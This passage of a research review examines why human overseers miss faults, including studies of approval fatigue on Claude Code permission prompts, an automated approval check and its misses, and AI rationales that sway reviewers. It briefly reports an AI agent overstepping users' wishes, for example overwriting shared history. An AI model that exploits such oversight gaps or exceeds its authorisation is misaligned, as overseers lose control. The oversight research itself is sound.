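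| Decision fatigue | Making many demanding decisions in a row | Rest, or fewer decisions |
| Low-prevalence effect | Faults being rare among the items | More frequent faults, with feedback |

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, depends on signals that vanish if nobody is looking. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such tasks with the work of radiologists, who can study an image for as long as they like. An approval prompt is more like the radiologist's image, because it stays on the screen until the programmer answers. A programmer who watches an agent's actions scroll past, ready to stop it, has a task much more like Mackworth's.

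Habituation is harder to separate from tiredness in ordinary work, because people who see a prompt for the hundredth time have usually been working for a while. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at first, and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the last batches. The trend was clear for only two of the three, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. They seem to have been labelling automatically, but tiredness could have produced the same pattern, and three people are too few to show how common it is. People who checked the claims in AI-written reports for *DeepFact* (2026) also became less attentive over long sessions.

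### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions uses up the capacity to make good ones. A study of Israeli parole hearings found that judges granted parole more often early in the day and after a food break, but critics replied that the effect was probably overestimated. The laboratory research behind the idea, on ego depletion, has also held up poorly. Inzlicht writes in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that most of more than 1,000 depletion studies relied on brief tasks too weak to tire anyone. He thinks the more convincing recent evidence looks like ordinary fatigue.

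The most careful field test of decision fatigue so far is Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. A journal accepted their plan before they saw the data, so they could not pick the analysis with the most striking result. They modelled fatigue as an increase in λ, which in rational inattention theory measures how hard it is to attend to information. If this was right, tired nurses would rely more on the rating they usually gave for a type of complaint, and would rate more cases as urgent to be safe.

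The researchers compared two groups of nurses answering calls in the afternoon. One group was near the end of a shift and had, on average, worked for 6.5 hours and taken 26 calls. The other had been working for about half an hour. The system assigned callers almost at random, so both groups dealt with similar patients. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break. Neither comparison showed the predicted changes. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

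That figure makes the evidence against small effects look stronger than it is. Under the statistical model, enormous effects were plausible, so even a small real effect would have counted as evidence for no effect. The estimates are more informative. They exclude effects as large as the researchers had set out to find, but in the shift comparison, tired nurses could still have given slightly higher urgency ratings, by up to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The main tests also used only about 9,600 and 3,800 of the calls. Since nobody checked the ratings against what happened to the patients, the study cannot show whether tired nurses missed more emergencies.

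Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15 per cent of calls at about eight in the morning and to 21 per cent at around midnight. Different people call at night, when other clinics are closed, so the higher rate is not necessarily a sign of fatigue.

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) used time of day as a measure of fatigue. Across two million appointments with Israeli military doctors, the share of patients who received sick leave fell from 12.4 per cent at eight in the morning to 8.0 per cent at four in the afternoon. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3 to 3.0 per cent, with a dip after lunch. Antibiotic prescriptions and spinal X-rays, which the researchers chose because earlier work had linked them to fatigue, showed no consistent trend. Sick leave may have fallen because sicker soldiers book earlier appointments.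 The researchers also interpreted both the fall in sick leave and the rise in referrals as signs of fatigue. Andersson and colleagues had criticised this practice of attributing changes in either direction to fatigue.

Other recent studies suggest that workload may matter more than time worked. Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, looked for questionable decisions and preventable problems, such as prescribing two drugs that counteract each other, among 43 hospital doctors. These were no more common after several days of work in a row, but each extra patient raised the odds of at least one that day by about 11 per cent. At the rates in the study, each extra patient would raise the odds by about 9 per cent even if doctors were equally careful with everyone, because more patients mean more chances for something to go wrong. In October 2026, *Decision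 volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* reported that intensive-care doctors who made decisions at a higher rate felt more decision fatigue at the end of a shift, though average changes over a shift were small.

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, published in January 2026, still treats decision fatigue as established, based on 23 articles. The better-controlled evidence supports a narrower claim. People get tired, and very long or intense work may well harm their judgment, but a normal shift of demanding decisions does not reliably make experienced staff decide differently. Critics of exhaustive review therefore need evidence from the task in question that decisions get worse over the day.

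### Why people miss rare faults

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. When half of the images contained a target, people missed about 7 per cent of the targets. When one image in a hundred contained a target, they missed about 30 per cent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this low-prevalence effect as very robust, although in some experiments the misses were partly due to people pressing the "absent" key too quickly.

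Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30 per cent of cancers when the images were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

People miss rare targets more often than common ones even when they search for both in the same session, so tiredness cannot be the whole explanation. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found this pattern and notes that a general loss of vigilance should affect both targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game about baggage screening. Players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15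 per cent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, overseers who catch an AI system's common mistakes may be much worse at catching its rare ones.

Part of the effect is a sensible response to the base rate. In a hypothetical example, an overseer's suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for sound outputs and 2.5 for faulty ones. The overseer rejects any output that raises suspicion above some threshold.

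If half of the outputs are faulty, a threshold of 1.25 produces the fewest errors. It catches 89 per cent of the faults and rejects 11 per cent of the sound outputs. If only 2 per cent are faulty, an overseer who kept that threshold would be wrong 11 per cent of the time, nearly always by rejecting a sound output. The best threshold at that rate is about 2.8, which reduces errors to 1.5 per cent but catches only 38 per cent of the faults. The overseer is still equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, but needs much stronger evidence to reject an output.

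In general, if p is the share of outputs that are faulty, the overseer should reject an output when the evidence is more likely to come from a faulty output than from a sound one by a factor of at least

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 2 per cent, this factor is 49 if missed faults and false alarms count equally. Rest may sharpen the overseer's perception, but it does not change the base rate p. If a missed fault counted 49 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold would return to 1.25.

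When targets are rare, real searchers raise their threshold and, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, also tend to give up sooner on images that contain none. Wolfe's group tried forcing people to slow down, but this did not raise detection. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, it was one of seven remedies the group tested, and having two people search together did not work either. The only remedy that worked was showing occasional bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on the answers. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as they would if their threshold had dropped.

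This is a reason to doubt rules that set a minimum time for each approval. It also gives some support to planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, provided overseers learn which ones they missed. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An organisation that can afford a second, separate reviewer may therefore gain little from planting errors instead, beyond measuring how many its reviewers miss.

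## Experiments with people who oversee AI

Researchers can plant faults among an AI agent's requests, much as they have planted test images among breast scans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks with the company's agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluators were looking for. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. A research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

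The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also tested auto mode, which uses language models to approve or block each action, and it blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6 per cent. This is hardly more than auto mode alone would have stopped, because the testers caught only 5 per cent of the commands that it missed.

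Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but habituation and the rarity of dangerous commands could also produce the difference. Each tester met only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Any decline over the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who had barely begun still approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

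Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval as the default for most of its customers. The testers were working on someone else's project, in an environment they could assume was disposable. A programmer whose customer database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a subtler command would have been harder to spot.

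Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. In ordinary use, people reject about 3 per cent of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. If the testers rejected harmless commands at a similar rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a harmless one. That would mean they were paying some attention, but far too little to protect anyone.

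Every tester had to answer every prompt. The experiment is good evidence that this form of full review caught few faults. It cannot show whether a lighter requirement would have made people more careful or helped them catch more faults, because it had no group that saw only a few prompts, perhaps the riskiest ones.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of its plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but rejecting a plan does not necessarily mean that the user found a fault in it. A user may reject a sound plan because they thought of a simpler approach or had forgotten to mention a requirement. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. Still, the contrast shows that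 users do not approve whatever the agent proposes.

Many people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An organisation that looks only at its record of approvals would miss every action that ran without a prompt.

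Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. The modes were not assigned at random, so people may have used them for different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out harm in unflagged sessions.

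Auto mode also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports that auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage over the automated check because they know what they meant. The testers lacked this advantage because the projects were not theirs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

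### Showing overseers more

In auto mode, an automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations in case they led the check to a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the check did worse on a test of actions that overstepped the user's wishes. When it read only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The check is a program, so fatigue cannot explain why it became less accurate with more material.

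Explanations can also persuade people. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 volunteers from MIT Solve's wider community decided which of 48 real entries to a health equity competition should go through to the next round. The researchers randomly varied whether these screeners had no AI help, a recommendation alone from the language model GPT-4, or the same recommendation with a written rationale.

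Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had AI help of either kind. The rationales made no clear difference on factual criteria. But on matters of opinion, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

Following the AI more often would improve decisions if its advice were better than the screeners' own judgment. A conference version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that screeners decided better with either kind of AI help than without it, but that adding rationales did not improve their decisions further. A later revision, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that only the bare recommendations improved decisions,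 and that rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. The panel could be wrong about which ideas would succeed, so these results measure agreement with experts rather than accuracy.

In records of mouse movements, screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for rejecting an entry overruled it more often, particularly when they had a rationale to examine. They may have found weak reasoning by reading closely, or those who already disagreed with the AI may have been looking for reasons to overrule it.

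SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes another experiment on explanations, by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. Participants caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers, and 37.5 per cent when it gave only an estimate of how likely it was to be right. The first version of their paper presented this as a "persuasion paradox", but the result is weaker than it looks. In the revised version, the differences between the four kinds of support fall just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers conclude that no single kind always works.

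An explanation may also take attention away from the thing it explains. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a nursing rota. When given explanations, participants looked more at the explanations and less at the rota. Many welcomed the explanations, but these did not clearly change how often participants accepted the advice or how confident they felt. If attention is limited, requiring an explanation with every request may lead overseers to check the request itself less.

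Explanations do help when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports this with maze puzzles, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. A person can follow a route drawn on a maze and see whether it hits a wall, but a fluent paragraph about whether an idea is original gives them much less to check. This may be why the rationales in the MIT Solve experiment swayed people most on matters of opinion.

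### Evidence that contradicts the AI

An AI's explanation is hardly independent evidence about whether the AI is right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested what doctors do when they see independent evidence that an AI is wrong. In two experiments, 223 doctors treated fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

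The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 doctors, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70 per cent recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
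|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: average effectiveness rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average effectiveness rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

In both experiments, the doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and rated it more effective for them. In the first experiment, the doctors' opinion of the AI's reliability made no clear difference. The researchers did not ask about it in the second.

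Following the labels also limited what the doctors could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, on average, too few to show how such patients would do without the drug. They had a much better comparison for the "less sensitive" patients, and their average rating of 51 was almost exactly right. In the second experiment, however, the doctors gave the useless drug an average rating of 47, even though they treated about 11 "less sensitive" patients, left about 19 untreated, and saw roughly the same share of each group recover.

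These doctors had all the information they needed to discover the error, but they took in the results one at a time and apparently did not put them together. Requiring overseers to review every outcome would not solve this problem if it only meant showing them each one. A table comparing recovery with and without the drug, separately for each label, might have solved it, but the researchers did not test one.

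The doctors' trust in the AI may also have been more reasonable than it looks. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them that the system was experimental, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications. The AI may not have caused their belief that the useless drug worked either, since people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The experiment had no group without labels, so the clearest evidence of the AI's influence is the gap between the two ratings.

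People do not necessarily benefit from being able to consult a better source. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

### Making overseers answer first

If overseers accept advice without thinking, a rule could require them to think first, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Much of the hope for using it in AI oversight comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analysed answers from 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it failed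 to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose their own answer first, wait thirty seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
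| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of participants who followed the wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent and more than tripled the share of right answers. But people who had no AI did much better on the same meals, so forcing undid only part of the harm caused by the wrong suggestions.

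Forcing made no real difference to the score across all meals. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing groups got about 67 per cent right, compared with 72 per cent of those who saw the suggestion at once. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that the forcing groups caught more bad advice partly by rejecting more good advice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from accepting bad advice compared with rejecting good advice.

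The three forcing methods did not differ clearly from one another, so the experiment does not show that the benefit comes from committing to an answer. Participants also tended to dislike and distrust the AI more in the conditions where they caught more of its mistakes. An organisation that chose the approval system its overseers preferred might therefore choose one that catches fewer mistakes.

The people in this experiment were not experts and the stakes were low, but professionals also follow wrong advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from wrong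 advice comes from smaller or non-randomised studies, but notes that such advice misled even doctors with training in AI.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering before seeing an AI's verdict would protect medical professionals. In the study, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half, chosen at random, saw the AI's verdict before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

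The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it judged nine of the first ten sounds correctly, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Afterwards, only six people mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

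Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the people who answered first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI first. That gap is little more than one sound per person, and with 24 people in each group, its margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. However, the overall pattern across the four blocks differed between the groups by more than chance would readily explain. The result is therefore seriously disappointing for supporters of cognitive forcing, but it is only weak evidence that the method does harm.

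People's initial answers were not clearly less accurate in the later blocks than in the first. But as the AI became less reliable, their final answers became worse than their initial ones. Answering first gave people an independent opinion, but the method failed because they abandoned that opinion too often.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their initial answers had clearly dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI had not clearly dropped until the fourth. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent may have encouraged people to blame themselves for the growing number of disagreements. Over the whole session, confidence in the final answers and trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount, a little over a third of a point on five-point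 scales.

A separate experiment with 440 people fits their account. Salvador (2026) reports in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* that people were less confident when advice that supposedly came from an AI contradicted their judgments, and that the drop was larger among those who rejected the advice. An overseer who rightly overrules an AI may therefore feel less sure of their judgment afterwards. However, lower confidence does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, and it is sometimes justified.

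In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, to give participants another clue that the system had broken down. The AI's errors and the mismatched images appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. People who answered first saw the mismatch both before and after the AI's verdict, which may have unsettled them more. Their initial answers did not get much worse, so the mismatch probably did not make the sounds much harder to classify, but it could have made people more willing to give up their answers. Everyone also did the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the results.

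Forcing helped with meals but not with heart sounds, possibly because people could check the meals. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and someone who had already looked at the plate could see that it had missed the bread. A doctor who hears a faint murmur and learns that the AI disagrees has no comparable check, because replaying the recording only gives them the same sound they were unsure about. If this explanation is right, requiring overseers to answer first should work best where they can compare the AI's answer with something definite, and should add little where both judgments are uncertain.

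A milder form of forcing gives people only part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by de Jong and colleagues, *Cognitive forcing for better decision-making*, which presents such partial explanations as a way to reduce overreliance on AI. People have to look at the case to fill in a missing step, but they can click "approve" without looking at it. However, the part they are given still comes from the AI and can mislead them, and a programmer who gets forty requests in a morning might soon fill in the gaps by habit.

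### Asking for reasons

A rule that requires overseers to give reasons is meant to show that they made their own judgment. *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives reason to doubt that it does. The researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

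The specialists went along with the agent on 86 per cent of these decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. Afterwards, more than half felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

The experiment shows that someone can write a competent justification for a choice that a coin flip largely determined, and an auditor reading the file would take the writer for a thoughtful expert. It does not show that these specialists would have accepted a bad argument, because both options were defensible and following the agent was not a mistake. The specialists also gave their reasons after finishing the task, so the experiment does not test accountability announced in advance, the kind that Lerner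 and Tetlock found useful.

### Prompting doubt

Cognitive forcing makes a person think about every case, while a warning can show them which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such warnings with 72 doctors who had training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

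One group of doctors saw only the model's recommendations. The other also saw how accurate the model was on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings behind the traffic light. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the second group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher on average, though the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

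Doctors may have done better because the traffic light's warnings made them think, or because the warnings gave them extra information about where the errors were. An average score also doesn't show whether doctors became too suspicious of sound recommendations. A trial that also included some doctors who saw warnings at random would help separate the effect of doubt from that of information.

Half of the recommendations in the trial contained planted errors, far more than an overseer of a good system would normally see. Suppose, with invented figures, that the light turns red for 80 per cent of faulty recommendations and 10 per cent of sound ones. If half of all recommendations are faulty, a red light is right 89 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent are faulty, it is right only 14 per cent of the time, and overseers may learn to ignore it. If all the models share a misconception, a green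 light will reassure the doctor about a mistake that the doctor needs to catch.

Even an overseer who has doubts may not act on them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to that advice almost stopped saying they did not know. They gave correct answers about a third as often as people without AI, but were nearly twice as confident.

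When participants were rewarded for correct answers and penalised for wrong ones, they followed the AI less, answered more accurately and admitted ignorance more often, as we would expect from rational inattention when mistakes matter more. Even then, they admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI. The experiment tested a worst case, since the AI's advice was always wrong, and answering a quiz is not the same as approving an agent's action. Still, a prompt that offers only "approve" and "reject" gives an unsure overseer no way to ask for help. Adding a third option would be easy, but these results suggest that few people would choose it while the AI's answer was on the screen.

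## Experiments and repository data on code review

A code reviewer can ask for changes before deciding, which a simple approve-or-reject prompt doesn't allow. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, describes the usual process. A developer submits a change, often as a pull request, which is a proposal to add edits to the shared code. One or more colleagues read the edits in a tool such as GitHub and comment on whatever looks wrong or unclear. The developer replies and revises the change, and the cycle repeats until the reviewers approve. The developer can then merge the change into the codebase.

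Many projects expect a review of every substantial change but let reviewers decide how to read it. For *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers work through 25 real changes. They usually started by finding out what a change was for. With complicated changes, they often narrowed the scope of the review or divided the code by difficulty instead of reading it from top to bottom. They approved only five of the 25 changes straight away. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers missed, so the study doesn't show whether these methods work.

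### One instruction and two checklists

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether a checklist helps reviewers find security faults. They analysed reviews by 150 people, mostly professional software engineers, who each read 160 lines of code that registered new users of a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. When the database returned an error, the program copied the user's private details into a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

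The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received no special instructions. Another read a definition of a vulnerability and learned that the researchers were interested in security. The other two received the same instruction as the second group, plus a checklist, and were asked to work through every item. One checklist had 22 items, some irrelevant to this code, and the other had seven, all relevant. The review software warned people who tried to finish with items unanswered.

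| What reviewers received | People | Found the logging fault | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Security instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Security instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Counting both vulnerabilities together, people without instructions found 12 per cent and people with only the instruction found 54 per cent. The instruction therefore made detection about 4.4 times as probable, which is a very large effect for so little text. The paper's abstract gives the increase in probability as eightfold, but that figure is the increase in the odds (the chance of detection divided by the chance of a miss).

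Neither checklist added a clear benefit. The group with the tailored checklist found 57 per cent of the vulnerabilities, three or four percentage points more than the group with the instruction alone. The margin of error is at least 15 points either way, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Still, the conditions favoured a checklist, since the short version was almost a list of hints.

Participants' comments suggest several reasons why the checklists did not help more. Some people ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to answer it. One participant had considered MD5 a good choice, and a reviewer who believes that can look at the right line and still honestly answer that the password protection is adequate. The checklists did help some participants, who said that an item had sent them back to code they had already read, where they noticed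 the fault.

The instruction may have worked partly by making people expect a vulnerability. Reviewers who think faults are common should need less evidence before reporting one, as the earlier threshold example showed. Braz and colleagues do not report how often people flagged sound code, so their results cannot distinguish better judgment from greater suspicion. They also removed other known problems from the code, so the experiment could not show whether people looking for security faults missed ordinary bugs. Each person saw the instruction only once, and programmers who see it on every change might soon stop noticing it.

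### Giving each reviewer a different job

If a narrow focus helps people find one kind of fault, a team could give each member a different focus. Researchers tested this idea in the 1990s on formal inspections, an older, more structured practice that today's code review developed from. Several inspectors separately searched a document for faults, then met to combine their findings.

In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students, in teams of three, inspect documents describing what a piece of software should do. Some inspectors had no particular method, some used a general checklist, and others each followed a "scenario", a set of questions and steps for finding one class of fault. Members of the same team followed different scenarios.

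The scenario method found the most faults, while the checklist did no better than having no method. Inspectors with scenarios found more of the faults they were looking for and no fewer of the others, which partly answers the worry that a narrow focus makes people miss everything else. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, a follow-up by Porter and Votta, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and again found that scenarios did best and that the checklist did not help.

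The scenarios differed from the checklist by narrowing the search and by telling people how to carry it out. Either difference could explain their advantage. Later experiments have also had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one in which a checklist helped undergraduates find more faults and halved the number of false alarms, and others in which it made no clear difference. Even so, the scenario experiments suggest that an organisation could make the team responsible for examining everything and give each reviewer a part they can do well.

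### Forcing reviewers through every item

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of an exhaustive-review requirement in programming, reported in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* They hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the work of 67. Each developer reviewed one small change of 31 lines and two large ones of 233 and 490 lines, which contained 22 faults in total.

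One group of developers reviewed the code however they liked, a second had an 18-item checklist they could use in any order, and a third had a guided version of the same checklist. The software took the third group through the code one class or method at a time, highlighted the relevant lines, and required them to mark each item as checked before continuing.

The guided checklist was associated with finding more faults in the small change, but people did better with the ordinary checklist in one of the two large changes. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons, in *Checklists make for better software*, that the guided version "limits the individual approach" in a complex task. This fits how experienced reviewers choose their own route through a complicated change. It also fits the earlier calculation, in which an overseer who must get oriented in every item has little time left to search any of them.

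But the evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers found no strong overall relationship between the type of guidance and performance, and only 16 of the original 70 developers had the guided version. With three tasks and several comparisons, one or two apparent benefits could easily arise by chance. Most participants rarely reviewed code, and more than half had worked over eight hours that day. All three groups found few of the faults.

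The study also tested whether checklists help by reducing cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory. After each review, participants rated its difficulty and their effort. The ordinary checklist may have reduced the load somewhat, but people who reported a higher load found more faults, perhaps because they tried harder.

### Files at the end of the list

Reviewers who have to read everything may not read it all equally carefully. Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked whether a file's place in the list affects the chance that a reviewer finds a fault in it. They recruited developers online to review a change of five files, each about 50 lines long, and analysed the work of 106 of them.

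The researchers planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. One denied some customers a discount that the program's documentation promised, and the other doubled the shipping cost for customers in the United Kingdom. For about half of the participants, chosen at random, the researchers swapped the positions of the two files by renaming them.

| | File shown first | File shown last |
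|---|---|---|
| Found the discount bug | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Found the shipping bug | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Moving the discount bug from first to last reduced the odds of finding it by 64 per cent and the probability by about 41 per cent. Later papers sometimes misreport the 64 per cent as the fall in probability. The smaller difference for the shipping bug could be due to chance, but the results are too imprecise to show that position mattered more for one bug than for the other.

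Participants had the first file on the screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last file for 6.1. Some of the extra time may have gone to understanding the change as a whole, which reviewers have to do at the start. But the last file received less attention even though nobody in the experiment had to read forty files or review code all day. Requiring every file to appear on the screen would have made no difference, because every file already did.

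About three-quarters of the participants denied that the position of either bug had affected whether they found it. Developers seem more willing to accept that position matters in general. In a survey of 1,355 developers reported in *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), 64 per cent were concerned that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs or were unsure whether it might, and only 10 per cent considered it the best order. These opinions show what annoys reviewers, but the denials in the experiment are a reason not to rely on people's own accounts of what they miss.

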